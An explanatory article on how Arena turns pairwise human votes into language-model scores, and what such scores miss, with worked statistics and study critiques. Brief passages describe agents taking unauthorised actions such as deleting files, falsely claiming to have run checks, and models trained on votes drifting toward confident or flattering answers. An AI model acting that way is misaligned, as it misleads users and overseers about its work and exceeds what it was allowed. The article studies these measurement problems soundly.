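# What Pairwise Preference Rankings of Language Models Leave Out

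## How pairwise votes become a single score

In a pairwise preference ranking of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), each person reads two answers to the same request and picks the one they like better. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a single number for each language model, called its preference score. The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026.

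Most tests of language models use fixed questions with known answers, which makes them cheap to run and repeatable. But the questions can leak into the text that models learn from, and much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a wedding toast or advice about a difficult colleague, has no answer key. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give both problems as reasons for using live human judgement. They chose comparisons over marks out of ten because almost anyone can pick the better of two replies, while thousands of strangers will not apply the same marking scheme.

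### One vote

Suppose a visitor asks for a polite email turning down an invitation. Arena sends the request to two models and shows the two drafts side by side, without names. The visitor votes for one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone still undecided can continue the conversation with both models before voting. The names appear only after the vote. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Answers sometimes reveal which model wrote them, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker.

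By January 2024, Arena had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, with 77% of the conversations in English. The average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, and the average answer was 269 tokens long, or roughly 200 English words. A typical vote in that period was therefore based on one question and two fairly short answers. The basic calculation uses only which models were compared and which one won, so a vote against a draft because it got a date wrong counts the same as a vote against it because it sounded cold. An extension called style control also takes into account the answers' length and formatting.

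Arena chooses which models to compare. Its leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives publicly available models a roughly even chance of selection, but includes new and leading models more often. The score calculation reweights the votes to correct for this uneven sampling. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the public leaderboard. Developers may also test several unreleased variants under codenames before choosing one to publish.

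### From votes to scores

To turn the votes into scores, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It rests on one assumption: the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is the constant 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead. A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. A tie can enter the same calculation as a result halfway between a win and a loss.

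Arena publishes its scores on the scale that chess players know from their own ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Here A and B are the published scores. The two formulas differ only in their units, with one unit in the first equal to about 174 points in the second. Both use only the difference between two scores, so a score of 1500 has no meaning on its own, and adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any prediction.

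If two models have scores of 1322 and 1316, the exponent is −6/400, or −0.015, and 10 to that power is 0.966. The predicted win rate for the higher model is 1/1.966, or 50.9%. A gap of 100 points gives an exponent of −0.25 and a win rate of 1/1.562, or about 64%. Even with a lead that looks large on a leaderboard, the higher model is predicted to lose more than a third of its comparisons with the lower one.

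The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and A's predicted win rate against C is 76%, even if no visitor ever saw the two together. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without collecting thousands of votes for every possible pair.

The platform first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game, so the ratings depend partly on the order of the games. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that launched the site, announced the switch to Bradley–Terry, which calculates ratings from all the votes at once. LMSYS reported much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals, the ranges within which models' scores probably lie.

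Those intervals matter because the leading models' scores are so close. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard showed 427 models and 3,086,586 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 1549, one point above Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifteenth with 1527. By the formula, voters would prefer the first model to the fifteenth about 53% of the time. Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model with a score of 1352, would still win about 24% of its comparisons with the top model.

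Measuring such small gaps takes many votes. By a rough calculation, a model's win rate after 1,000 votes against one evenly matched opponent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. That equals about 22 points of score, the whole gap between first and fifteenth place. Distinguishing a six-point lead from a tie at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 13,000 votes between the two models. Chiang and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty by ranking a model behind another only if the other's confidence interval lay entirely above its own.

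With enough votes, sampling error shrinks to almost nothing, and the score becomes a very precise estimate of how often people prefer a model's answers. Collecting more votes does not show why people prefer those answers.

### What Arena runs now

Arena began as an academic project and is now a company that sells evaluation services to the developers whose models it ranks. In June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. In October it announced a $200 million investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Its leaderboards now cover text chat, web search, questions about images and documents, website building, and making and editing images and video.

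Some of the newer rankings do without pairwise votes. Since June 2026 Arena has ranked agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and searching the web. In *Agent Arena* (2026), the company describes how it assigns models to work sessions at random and compares what happens. At launch it tracked five signals. Three came from users:

- whether they marked the task as a success
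- whether they praised the work more often than they complained about it
- whether they accepted the agent's attempts to act on their corrections.

The other two signals measured how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it called tools that do not exist. Both came from the agent's own record. Arena updated the signals in November.

In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that combines preference with factual accuracy, and in October it added an Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the index tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. For example, an agent might claim to have run a check it never ran. Arena would have had little reason to build these measures if it thought votes on chat answers already captured accuracy and honesty well. The Text leaderboard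 still ranks models by votes, and most research on preference rankings examines that leaderboard.

### Training on the same kind of judgement

Developers also use comparisons between answers to train the models themselves. Preference training adjusts a model so that it produces answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, prefer. Developers typically start with a model that can already follow instructions. They have it write two answers to the same prompt, ask a person to choose one, and repeat this many thousands of times. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers use these choices to train a reward model to predict which answer a person would choose. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The Bradley–Terry formula again converts scores into predicted choices, but each score now belongs to a single answer instead of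 a whole language model. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs.

If people favour confident answers, a good reward model will learn to score those answers higher. Even if nobody intends it, the language model will then give more confident answers, whether or not they are more accurate.

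Developers can use leaderboard votes directly in this process. Arena's *How It Works* says that the company shares some visitor feedback with developers. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its own pairwise votes, together with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. The experiment shows that training on votes can help a model win more votes. It is weaker evidence that the images improved in any other respect, because both the training votes and the votes behind the ranking came from Arena.

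### Construct validity

Psychologists have long measured qualities they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, which they call constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. The same problem arises with benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see how benchmark makers deal with it. They write that a model that does well on a valid test of intelligence is in some sense intelligent, while a high score on an invalid one may be irrelevant or misleading. They also published a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

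It is not entirely clear what the preference score is meant to measure. The heading on Arena's text leaderboard is a question about which model is best at everyday chat, but readers often use the ranking to judge which model is best overall. Researchers can test either interpretation in several ways.

One way to judge whether a ranking reflects a particular quality is to check whether the prompts call for it. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that these were diverse enough to cover a wide range of uses. But the conversations average 1.3 turns, which leaves little room for behaviour that develops slowly, such as a chatbot's growing agreement with a user's mistaken belief over several weeks.

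A valid score should also agree with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity) and differ from measures of unrelated ones (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. For convergent validity, Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's voters agreed well with expert raters, which is evidence against careless voting. It is weaker evidence that the votes reflect qualities neither group can see in a pair of short answers, or that they are free of tastes both groups share. For discriminant validity, a preference score that tracked the length of a model's answers would be a poor measure of their quality, even if it agreed with the experts.

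Another check is whether the score predicts how well people work. If the score measures how useful a model is, people should get more done or make fewer mistakes with a higher-scoring model than with a lower-scoring one. This is the most demanding check because it requires following people after they vote, which is difficult on a platform where comparisons are anonymous and one-off.

### Factor analysis

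Checking which of dozens of measures agree means interpreting a large table of correlations. Factor analysis does this by explaining the correlations through a few unobserved variables, called factors.

Suppose researchers test many language models in algebra, programming and physics, and find that models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others. The correlation is 0.72 between algebra and programming, 0.63 between algebra and physics, and 0.56 between programming and physics, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Could one underlying factor account for all three correlations?

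The simplest version of the method treats each test result as a multiple of the factor plus a remainder specific to that test. The multiplier is called the test's loading, and it measures how strongly the test is linked to the factor. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for physics therefore reproduce the correlations of 0.72 between algebra and programming, 0.63 between algebra and physics, and 0.56 between programming and physics. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, which is 81% for algebra and 49% for physics.

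The toy example fits perfectly because it has as many loadings to choose as correlations to explain. Real studies need more tests so that the factor model can fail to fit the data. Suppose the researchers add ratings of warmth and politeness, which correlate strongly with each other and hardly at all with the three tests. A single factor can't reproduce that pattern, so the analysis needs two, with the technical tests loading on one and the ratings of manner on the other. If the researchers then include the language models' preference scores, the loadings will show whether those scores vary with technical ability, with manner, or partly with each.

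Naming the factors is a matter of judgement. The researchers might call the first one "reasoning", but the arithmetic would be the same if it reflected how much each developer had spent on training. The method can find only measured differences among the models in the sample. If nobody tested the models for honesty, or if all of them were equally honest, the analysis would produce no honesty factor, however much honesty mattered to the people using them.

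## What a single score must discard in theory

Squeezing several qualities into one number loses information, however many people vote. Simple arithmetic shows what kinds of information disappear.

### Two different models with one score

Suppose voters care about two qualities, usefulness and honesty, and a model's preference score is a weighted sum of them. Usefulness has a weight of 0.9 and honesty a weight of 0.1. Model A rates 1.0 for usefulness and 0.2 for honesty, while model B rates 0.9 and 1.1. Their scores are

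A: (0.9 × 1.0) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.92

B: (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 1.1) = 0.92

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that A and B will each win half of their comparisons with each other, although B is slightly less useful and much more honest. Another million votes would only make the tie more certain. Nobody can recover a model's usefulness and honesty from its score of 0.92, because countless other combinations give the same total.

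Both the prompts and the voters set the weights. Honesty might have a weight of about 0.1 because it matters in only one conversation in ten, or because it matters in every conversation but voters care nine times as much about usefulness. A different mix of prompts or voters can change the ranking even if the models stay the same. If the two qualities had equal weights, A would score 0.6 and B 1.0. B would then lead by about 70 points on Arena's scale and win about 60% of their comparisons.

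Real judgements need not add up this neatly. A voter might reject any answer that contains an insult, however useful it is. But even in the simple case above, where judgements do add up, the score hides a large difference in honesty.

### A failure in one conversation out of 200

Suppose a model is evenly matched with its rival, except that in 1 of every 200 conversations it invents a court case and loses the vote. It wins half of the other 199, so its overall win rate is 0.995 × 50%, or 49.75%, which lowers its score by about 1.7 points on Arena's scale. Distinguishing that gap from a tie with 95% confidence would take roughly 150,000 votes between the two models. The model could also make up the difference by winning 50.25% of its other conversations instead of 50%, perhaps through slightly tidier formatting. If voters do not notice the invented case, it does not lower the model's score.

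A service that handles a million conversations would produce 5,000 of these failures a day. In a pairwise ranking, each failure that a voter catches counts as one loss, the same as a loss caused by a clumsy sentence.

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested something similar by adding long random strings to 5% of the outputs of systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone. The damaged systems fell to near the bottom on two measures of distance from the correct text, but the Bradley–Terry ranking stayed largely stable. Human inattention cannot explain this result, because a program picked the winner of each comparison by its closeness to the correct text. The problem is not unique to pairwise comparison, since a conventional measure based on matching characters also stayed largely stable.

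Levtsov and Ustalov see an advantage here too, since pairwise comparisons can identify strong models that other scores underrate because of a few bad errors. Giving those errors little weight is reasonable if the user only has to spend a minute rereading, but much less reasonable if an error deletes the user's files.

### Four ways a behaviour can go missing

In both examples, a behaviour's effect on the score is roughly the product of three things:

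how often prompts call for it × how often voters notice it × how much it sways their votes

If any of these is close to zero, so is the product. If people vote against the behaviour, the product is negative. A behaviour can therefore go missing from the score in four ways:

- **The prompts never call for it.** A short chat gives a model no opportunity to delete files without permission, so researchers have to measure rates of misconduct by agents separately.
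- **The voter cannot see it.** An invented court case can look just like a real one.
- **The voter sees it and gives it little weight.** Someone may notice that an answer is honest about its uncertainty and still choose the one with the clearer layout.
- **The voter dislikes it.** Someone hoping for praise of a business plan may vote against the answer that points out its fatal flaw.

If voters dislike a good behaviour, a model can score higher by abandoning it. In the other three cases, behaving badly lowers its score little or not at all. New prompts can test behaviour that ordinary chats never call for, and more time or a fact-checking tool can help voters see what they would otherwise miss. Neither remedy helps much when voters see the behaviour clearly and dislike it.

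In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models the gap between two answers inferred from votes as the true difference in value multiplied by the attention voters give to it, plus a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. A 50–50 split can therefore mean either that the answers are about equally good or that one is much better in a way voters missed. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

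In Xing's model, if voters are a tenth as attentive, it takes about a hundred times as many votes to establish which answer is better. If they are completely inattentive, no number of votes is enough.

### Voters who want different things

The examples so far give every voter the same weights. Real voters disagree, and researchers have measured differences by age and language. The ranking model does not account for who cast each vote, so it has to combine all voters' preferences.

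In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the voter is or what instructions they followed. They proved that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks each option by its average win rate against the others.

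Their proof that this can go wrong uses three options, which we can think of as three answers to the same question:

| Answer | Value to voters | Average value | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of voters, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 90% of voters, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, and B beats C in 90%. A has by far the highest average value and wins a majority against each of the others, but B has the highest average win rate and ranks first. On Arena's scale, the fitted scores would put B about 25 points ahead of A, which corresponds to B beating A about 54% of the time, when B actually wins 40% of their comparisons.

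B comes first because it very reliably beats C, a weak option. If C dropped out, A would lead, so the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the ranking. The rule also gives people a reason to vote tactically, because a supporter of A can help A by choosing C over B. On Arena, that voter would first have to recognise the anonymous models.

A similar reversal can occur even when voters agree. Xing constructed one in which every voter thinks A is better than B and B is better than C, but finds the difference between B and C much easier to see.

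Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate what the Borda result means for training with a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. The votes don't reflect this difference in stakes because they record only how many people preferred each answer, not how much it mattered to them.

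Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving strong preferences more weight can let a small group with extreme views control the ranking. They also find that ordinary preference learning gets the order of average values right if, broadly, the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer's value. The order can be wrong when some answers divide people much more than others do, as A does in the table.

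No calculation can always recover average values from votes alone. Suppose half of voters value answer A at 3 and half at −1, while everyone values answer B at 0. A is better on average, with a mean value of 1. If the two halves instead value A at 1 and −3, its mean falls to −1 and it is worse than B, but the vote splits evenly in both cases.

Votes can also hide how people's tastes are grouped. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations choosing among six models. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, opinions are more scattered. Both populations produce the same result in every pairwise comparison, and so the same leaderboard, with a, b and c at the top. Those three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but they are the three models that 40% of the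 first population like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues tested whether this could happen on Arena by simulating users whose tastes followed Arena's separate rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. A set of top-ranked models failed the test if too many users preferred the same outside model to every model in the set. For a top five, the limit was a fifth of users. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five when users' tastes clustered tightly, but passed when tastes were very scattered. The researchers' own ranking methods passed throughout. The simulation assumed that the kind of prompt determines users' tastes, so it shows that the problem is plausible on Arena but doesn't measure how many people it affects.

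### A reward model that reports disagreement

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single value. One version estimates an average and a spread. Another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. An answer that some people love and others hate will get a wide range, and a developer can then treat that answer cautiously.

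They tested this on a public dataset in which some labels reflect which answer is more helpful and others reflect which is less harmful. They trained the reward model on both kinds of label without marking which was which. Then they ran it on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

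An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-value version did so in 32.1% of pairs when the researchers used its average estimates, and in 13.4% when they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. With the second method, it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary requests 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

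This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. They also had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data so that the type of prompt would not give away the type of label. The method also depends on people disagreeing in their choices, so it cannot detect a problem that every voter misses, such as an invented court case.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

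Sometimes no ranking can match the majority preference on every pair of models, even when each voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces this problem back to the medieval writer Ramon Llull and to Condorcet, who formalised it as the voting paradox.

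A single person's choices can also be circular. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Someone might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for warmth, and C over A for brevity.

If model A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, a single score per model cannot represent all three results, because A would have to score both above and below C. If each of these win rates is 67%, Bradley–Terry would give the three models equal scores and predict a 50% win rate in each comparison. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative that can represent such cycles by giving each answer several numbers and comparing the whole sets.

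Another option is to stop looking for a single winner. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In the example above, it would choose each answer a third of the time. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compared how far the Nash method and the Borda count can fall short of the best possible average satisfaction. They consider the Borda count effectively equivalent to Arena's calculation. When votes respond sharply to differences in value, the worst case for Borda is at least about twice as bad as for the Nash method. But no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a better worst case than the Nash method, so some of the loss comes from the votes themselves.

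*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters and found widespread circles in language models' results on a multiple-choice exam. It used no human votes, and it counted an exam subject as having a circle if any of the many three-measure combinations it searched produced one.

Xing looked for circular patterns in about 15,000 real Arena votes between 32 models. These patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in results between pairs of models, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The excess is statistically significant, but the loss from using a single score was tiny. Inattentive voters or the mixing of different prompts and people could have caused the excess, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

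### Votes between near-identical models

Because Bradley–Terry uses only score differences, the odds of A beating B and of B beating C determine the odds of A beating C. This rule follows from Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available.

Economists have long suspected that the rule fails for options that are nearly the same. In a classic example, people compare two recordings of one piece of music. Listeners judge them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than you would expect from its general appeal.

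Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. For each kind of related pair, they estimated the multiplier that would make the score gap match the actual votes. The multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

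These figures leave out ties, which were more common between related models. Counting ties as half-wins, as Arena does, lowered the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, with more uncertainty. Votes tended to be more decisive when two models' answers were more alike in wording and format. This fits poorly with a simple theory of inattention, which would predict less decisive votes when answers are hard to tell apart.

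The effect matters most to a developer deciding whether a new version is better than the old one, because the published scores tend to make the two look more evenly matched than they are. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 votes comparing the two directly would measure the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

The effect hardly changes the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and correcting for the effect moved models by 2.2 points on average and none by more than 8. Ranking methods that allow circular preferences predicted new votes almost no better than plain Bradley–Terry did.

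### When one number is enough

These results support the view that a single score summarises the votes very well, but they do not show that the votes reflect everything that matters. If no voter notices that an answer cites an invented court case, a score can predict the votes perfectly and still contain no information about that error.

A broader defence is that good qualities may rise together. If more useful models are also more honest, a score based mostly on usefulness will rank models well on honesty too, provided the two qualities are correlated strongly enough. Take weights of 0.9 for usefulness and 0.1 for honesty again, and suppose that both qualities vary equally across models. If they are uncorrelated, the score's correlation with honesty is only 0.11. It rises to 0.58 if their correlation is 0.5, and to 0.92 if their correlation is 0.9, which would make the score a good guide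 to both.

If the correlation between usefulness and honesty is instead −0.3, the score's correlation with honesty is −0.19, and higher-scoring models tend to be slightly less honest. Researchers cannot determine from theory which of these cases describes real models. They have to measure many qualities in many models and see which ones are correlated.

Even a strong correlation might not last once developers train for the score. With these weights, an improvement in usefulness raises the score nine times as much as an equal improvement in honesty. A developer who has to choose between them will rank higher by working on usefulness, which could weaken the correlation.

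## Factor analysis of benchmark scores compared with Arena ratings

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 language models on 44 tasks, reduced the results to eight factors and compared each factor with Arena ratings. Models that did well on general language understanding and specialist questions tended to rank high on Arena, while those that did well on a factor called "entailment and bias" tended to rank low. The paper concluded that voters reward broad comprehension and confident recall, give too little weight to precision and deep reasoning, and penalise the caution that comes with avoiding bias.

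That is a stronger claim than that a single score must leave something out, because it specifies what is left out. But the comparison with Arena covers only 13 models, and its conclusions depend heavily on how the researchers named their factors.

### Sixty models and 44 tasks

The models came from 24 families. The open models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model whose count is the usual measure of its size. The commercial models included Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

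In 25 of the tasks, the model picked from fixed options, for example to say whether a film review was positive. In the other 19, it wrote an answer, such as a summary of a news article or the solution to a maths problem. The researchers wrote three prompts for each task and averaged the results. They scored most of the fixed-option tasks by matching the model's answer to the correct label, and used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to grade nearly all of the written answers.

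This produced a table with 60 rows and 44 columns. Comparing every pair of columns gives 946 correlations.

### Principal components or factor analysis

Principal component analysis and factor analysis are two common ways to condense a table like this. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It counts all variation, including variation that occurs in only one task, whereas factor analysis models only the variation that tasks share.

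Maimon and colleagues used a form of factor analysis called principal axis factoring. Its central equation is

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

R is the table of correlations between tasks, and Λ (lambda) contains each task's loadings on the eight factors. For each pair of tasks, ΛΛᵀ multiplies their loadings on each factor, as in the earlier one-factor example, and adds up the eight results. Ψ (psi) contains the variation specific to each task. A computer searches for the loadings that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the right-hand side and the real correlations.

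Every task has a correlation of 1 with itself, but only part of that 1 reflects variation shared with other tasks. The computer starts with an estimate of the shared part for each task, puts it in place of the 1, and calculates the loadings. It then uses those loadings to improve the estimates and repeats the process until they stop changing.

The choice of method changes the results in the earlier example, where algebra, programming and physics tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor. Factor analysis replaces the three 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, and attributes 65% of the total variation to the shared factor. Principal component analysis keeps the 1s, and its first component accounts for 76% of the variation, with loadings of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83. This makes the physics test look much more closely tied to the other two than it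 is, because the component includes some of the variation specific to physics.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis in effect assumes that no test has any error of its own. This is implausible for benchmarks, because a small change in a prompt's wording can shift the results. Factor analysis is therefore better for studying what underlies the scores. In practice, its advantage may be small. When Kearns predicted models' results on tasks left out of the analysis, a method built on factors had a lower average error than one built on principal components, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

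### Eight factors and their names

The researchers used two rules of thumb to settle on eight factors. Each factor had to explain more variation than a single task does, and together the factors had to explain about 85% of the variation. Different sets of loadings can reproduce the same correlations, so choosing the number of factors does not determine what the factors are.

Suppose every task has a loading of 0.8 on a general factor, and a second factor separates language tasks (0.4) from maths tasks (−0.4). Two language tasks then correlate at 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80, and a language task and a maths task correlate at 0.64 − 0.16, or 0.48. But we get the same correlations if language tasks load 0.85 on one factor and 0.28 on another, and maths tasks load 0.28 and 0.85. The factors are now a language skill and a maths skill, with no general ability. Statisticians call the change from one description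 to the other a rotation.

Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated and favors a few strong loadings on each. It tends to split a general ability into separate skills, as in the second description, so their results lack a general factor partly because of the method.

To name the factors, they described the tasks with the strongest loadings to two language models, asked for a skill that would fit each factor, and then edited the suggestions. They report that rewording the request did not change how the two models interpreted the factors.

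| Factor | Tasks with strong loadings |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | Spotting paraphrases (0.86), judging film reviews (0.83) |
| Entailment and bias | Two tests of whether one sentence supports another (0.92 and 0.89), social bias (0.73), exam questions in 57 subjects (0.64), grammar (0.57) |
| Long documents | Questions about a document (0.88), one-sentence news summaries (0.86) |
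| Instruction following | Open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions |
| Domain questions | Yes/no questions about a passage (0.84), medical exams (0.80) |
| Social and ethical judgement | Toxic comments (0.38), exam questions in 57 subjects (0.33), news summaries (−0.34), mixed reasoning tasks (−0.35) |
| Precision and fidelity | Faithful summaries (0.78), mathematics (0.49) |
| Graduate-level reasoning | Graduate science questions (0.68), synthetic reasoning problems (0.42), trivia (0.42) |

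Some of these factor names fit better than others. The strongest loading of any task on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variation in that task's scores. Some model rankings are also surprising. Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model, shares the top of the graduate-level reasoning factor with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to training on scientific material. The result could also mean that the factor measures something narrower than its name suggests.

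The eight factors are fairly stable. The researchers repeated the analysis with some of the data removed and with different numbers of factors, then measured the angle between the original and new sets of factors, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no overlap. Removing a random 30% of the models shifted the factors by less than 14°, and removing any one task shifted them by no more than 2.4°. With only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, and the angles reached 43° to 60°. With nine or ten, the original eight shifted by at most 26°, and the additional factors were redundant.

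These tests are good evidence that the patterns do not come from a handful of unusual models or tasks, but they cannot show that the factors are named correctly. The factors also described newer models less well. When the researchers derived the factors from 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of later ones, the mean squared error was between 0.32 and 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the earlier models.

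### The comparison with Arena

Thirteen of the 60 models also had Arena ratings. For each factor, Maimon and colleagues used the Spearman correlation to compare the order of the 13 models on that factor with their order on Arena. The correlation is 1 if the orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The table below gives all eight correlations and their published p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if the factor and the ratings were unrelated. The 95% intervals and the last column were recalculated for 13 models using standard approximate formulas.

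| Factor | Correlation with Arena | 95% interval | Printed p-value | Two-sided p-value for 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Domain questions | 0.65 | 0.15 to 0.88 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Long documents | 0.42 | −0.17 to 0.79 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Social and ethical judgement | 0.39 | −0.21 to 0.77 | 0.058 | 0.19 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 | −0.31 to 0.73 | 0.120 | 0.34 |
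| Instruction following | 0.25 | −0.35 to 0.70 | 0.130 | 0.41 |
| Precision and fidelity | 0.12 | −0.46 to 0.63 | 0.250 | 0.70 |
| Entailment and bias | −0.81 | −0.94 to −0.47 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Maimon and colleagues sort the factors into four categories. They call general language understanding and domain questions "Arena-rewarded" because scores on both the factors and their main tasks rise with Arena ratings.

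Precision and graduate-level reasoning are "under-recognized" in Arena ratings. The researchers argue that checking a figure or following a long derivation takes effort, so voters judge by fluency, brevity and apparent confidence instead.

Handling long documents, following instructions, and social and ethical judgement are "context-dependent". Voters reward these abilities when a prompt calls for them, but few people paste a long document into Arena and vote on the summaries.

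The entailment and bias factor is "Arena-penalized". The explanation offered is that models strong on this factor give cautious or rigid answers, which voters find less helpful.

These categories largely match the four ways a behaviour can be left out of a score, but they can't be derived from the correlations alone. Maimon and colleagues attribute the correlation of 0.25 for instruction following to a shortage of suitable prompts, and the correlation of 0.29 for graduate-level reasoning to voters' inattention. Nothing in the two numbers supports different explanations. The researchers inferred them from what the tasks involve and what they expected Arena's visitors to ask.

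Two models with almost identical Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, have very different profiles across the eight factors. Their ratings hide these differences, but this does not show that voters undervalue any of the models' strengths.

### What 13 models can show

The printed p-values are too small for a sample of 13. A correlation of 0.42 should have a two-sided p-value of about 0.15, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the printed value is 0.041. A one-sided test, which looks for a correlation in only one direction, would halve the expected value to about 0.08, which still doesn't match the printed one.

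After recalculation, three of the eight factors have correlations that pass the usual 0.05 threshold: general language understanding, domain questions, and entailment and bias. But testing eight factors makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by eight, to about 0.006, which leaves only the entailment and bias factor.

The claim that voters neglect precision has the weakest support. It requires a correlation close to zero, and the estimate for precision is 0.12, but the interval runs from −0.46 to 0.63. The true correlation could be nearly as high as the 0.65 for domain questions, which Maimon and colleagues count as rewarded. Even the gap between precision and general understanding, at 0.70, is uncertain, since a rough test gives a p-value of about 0.1.

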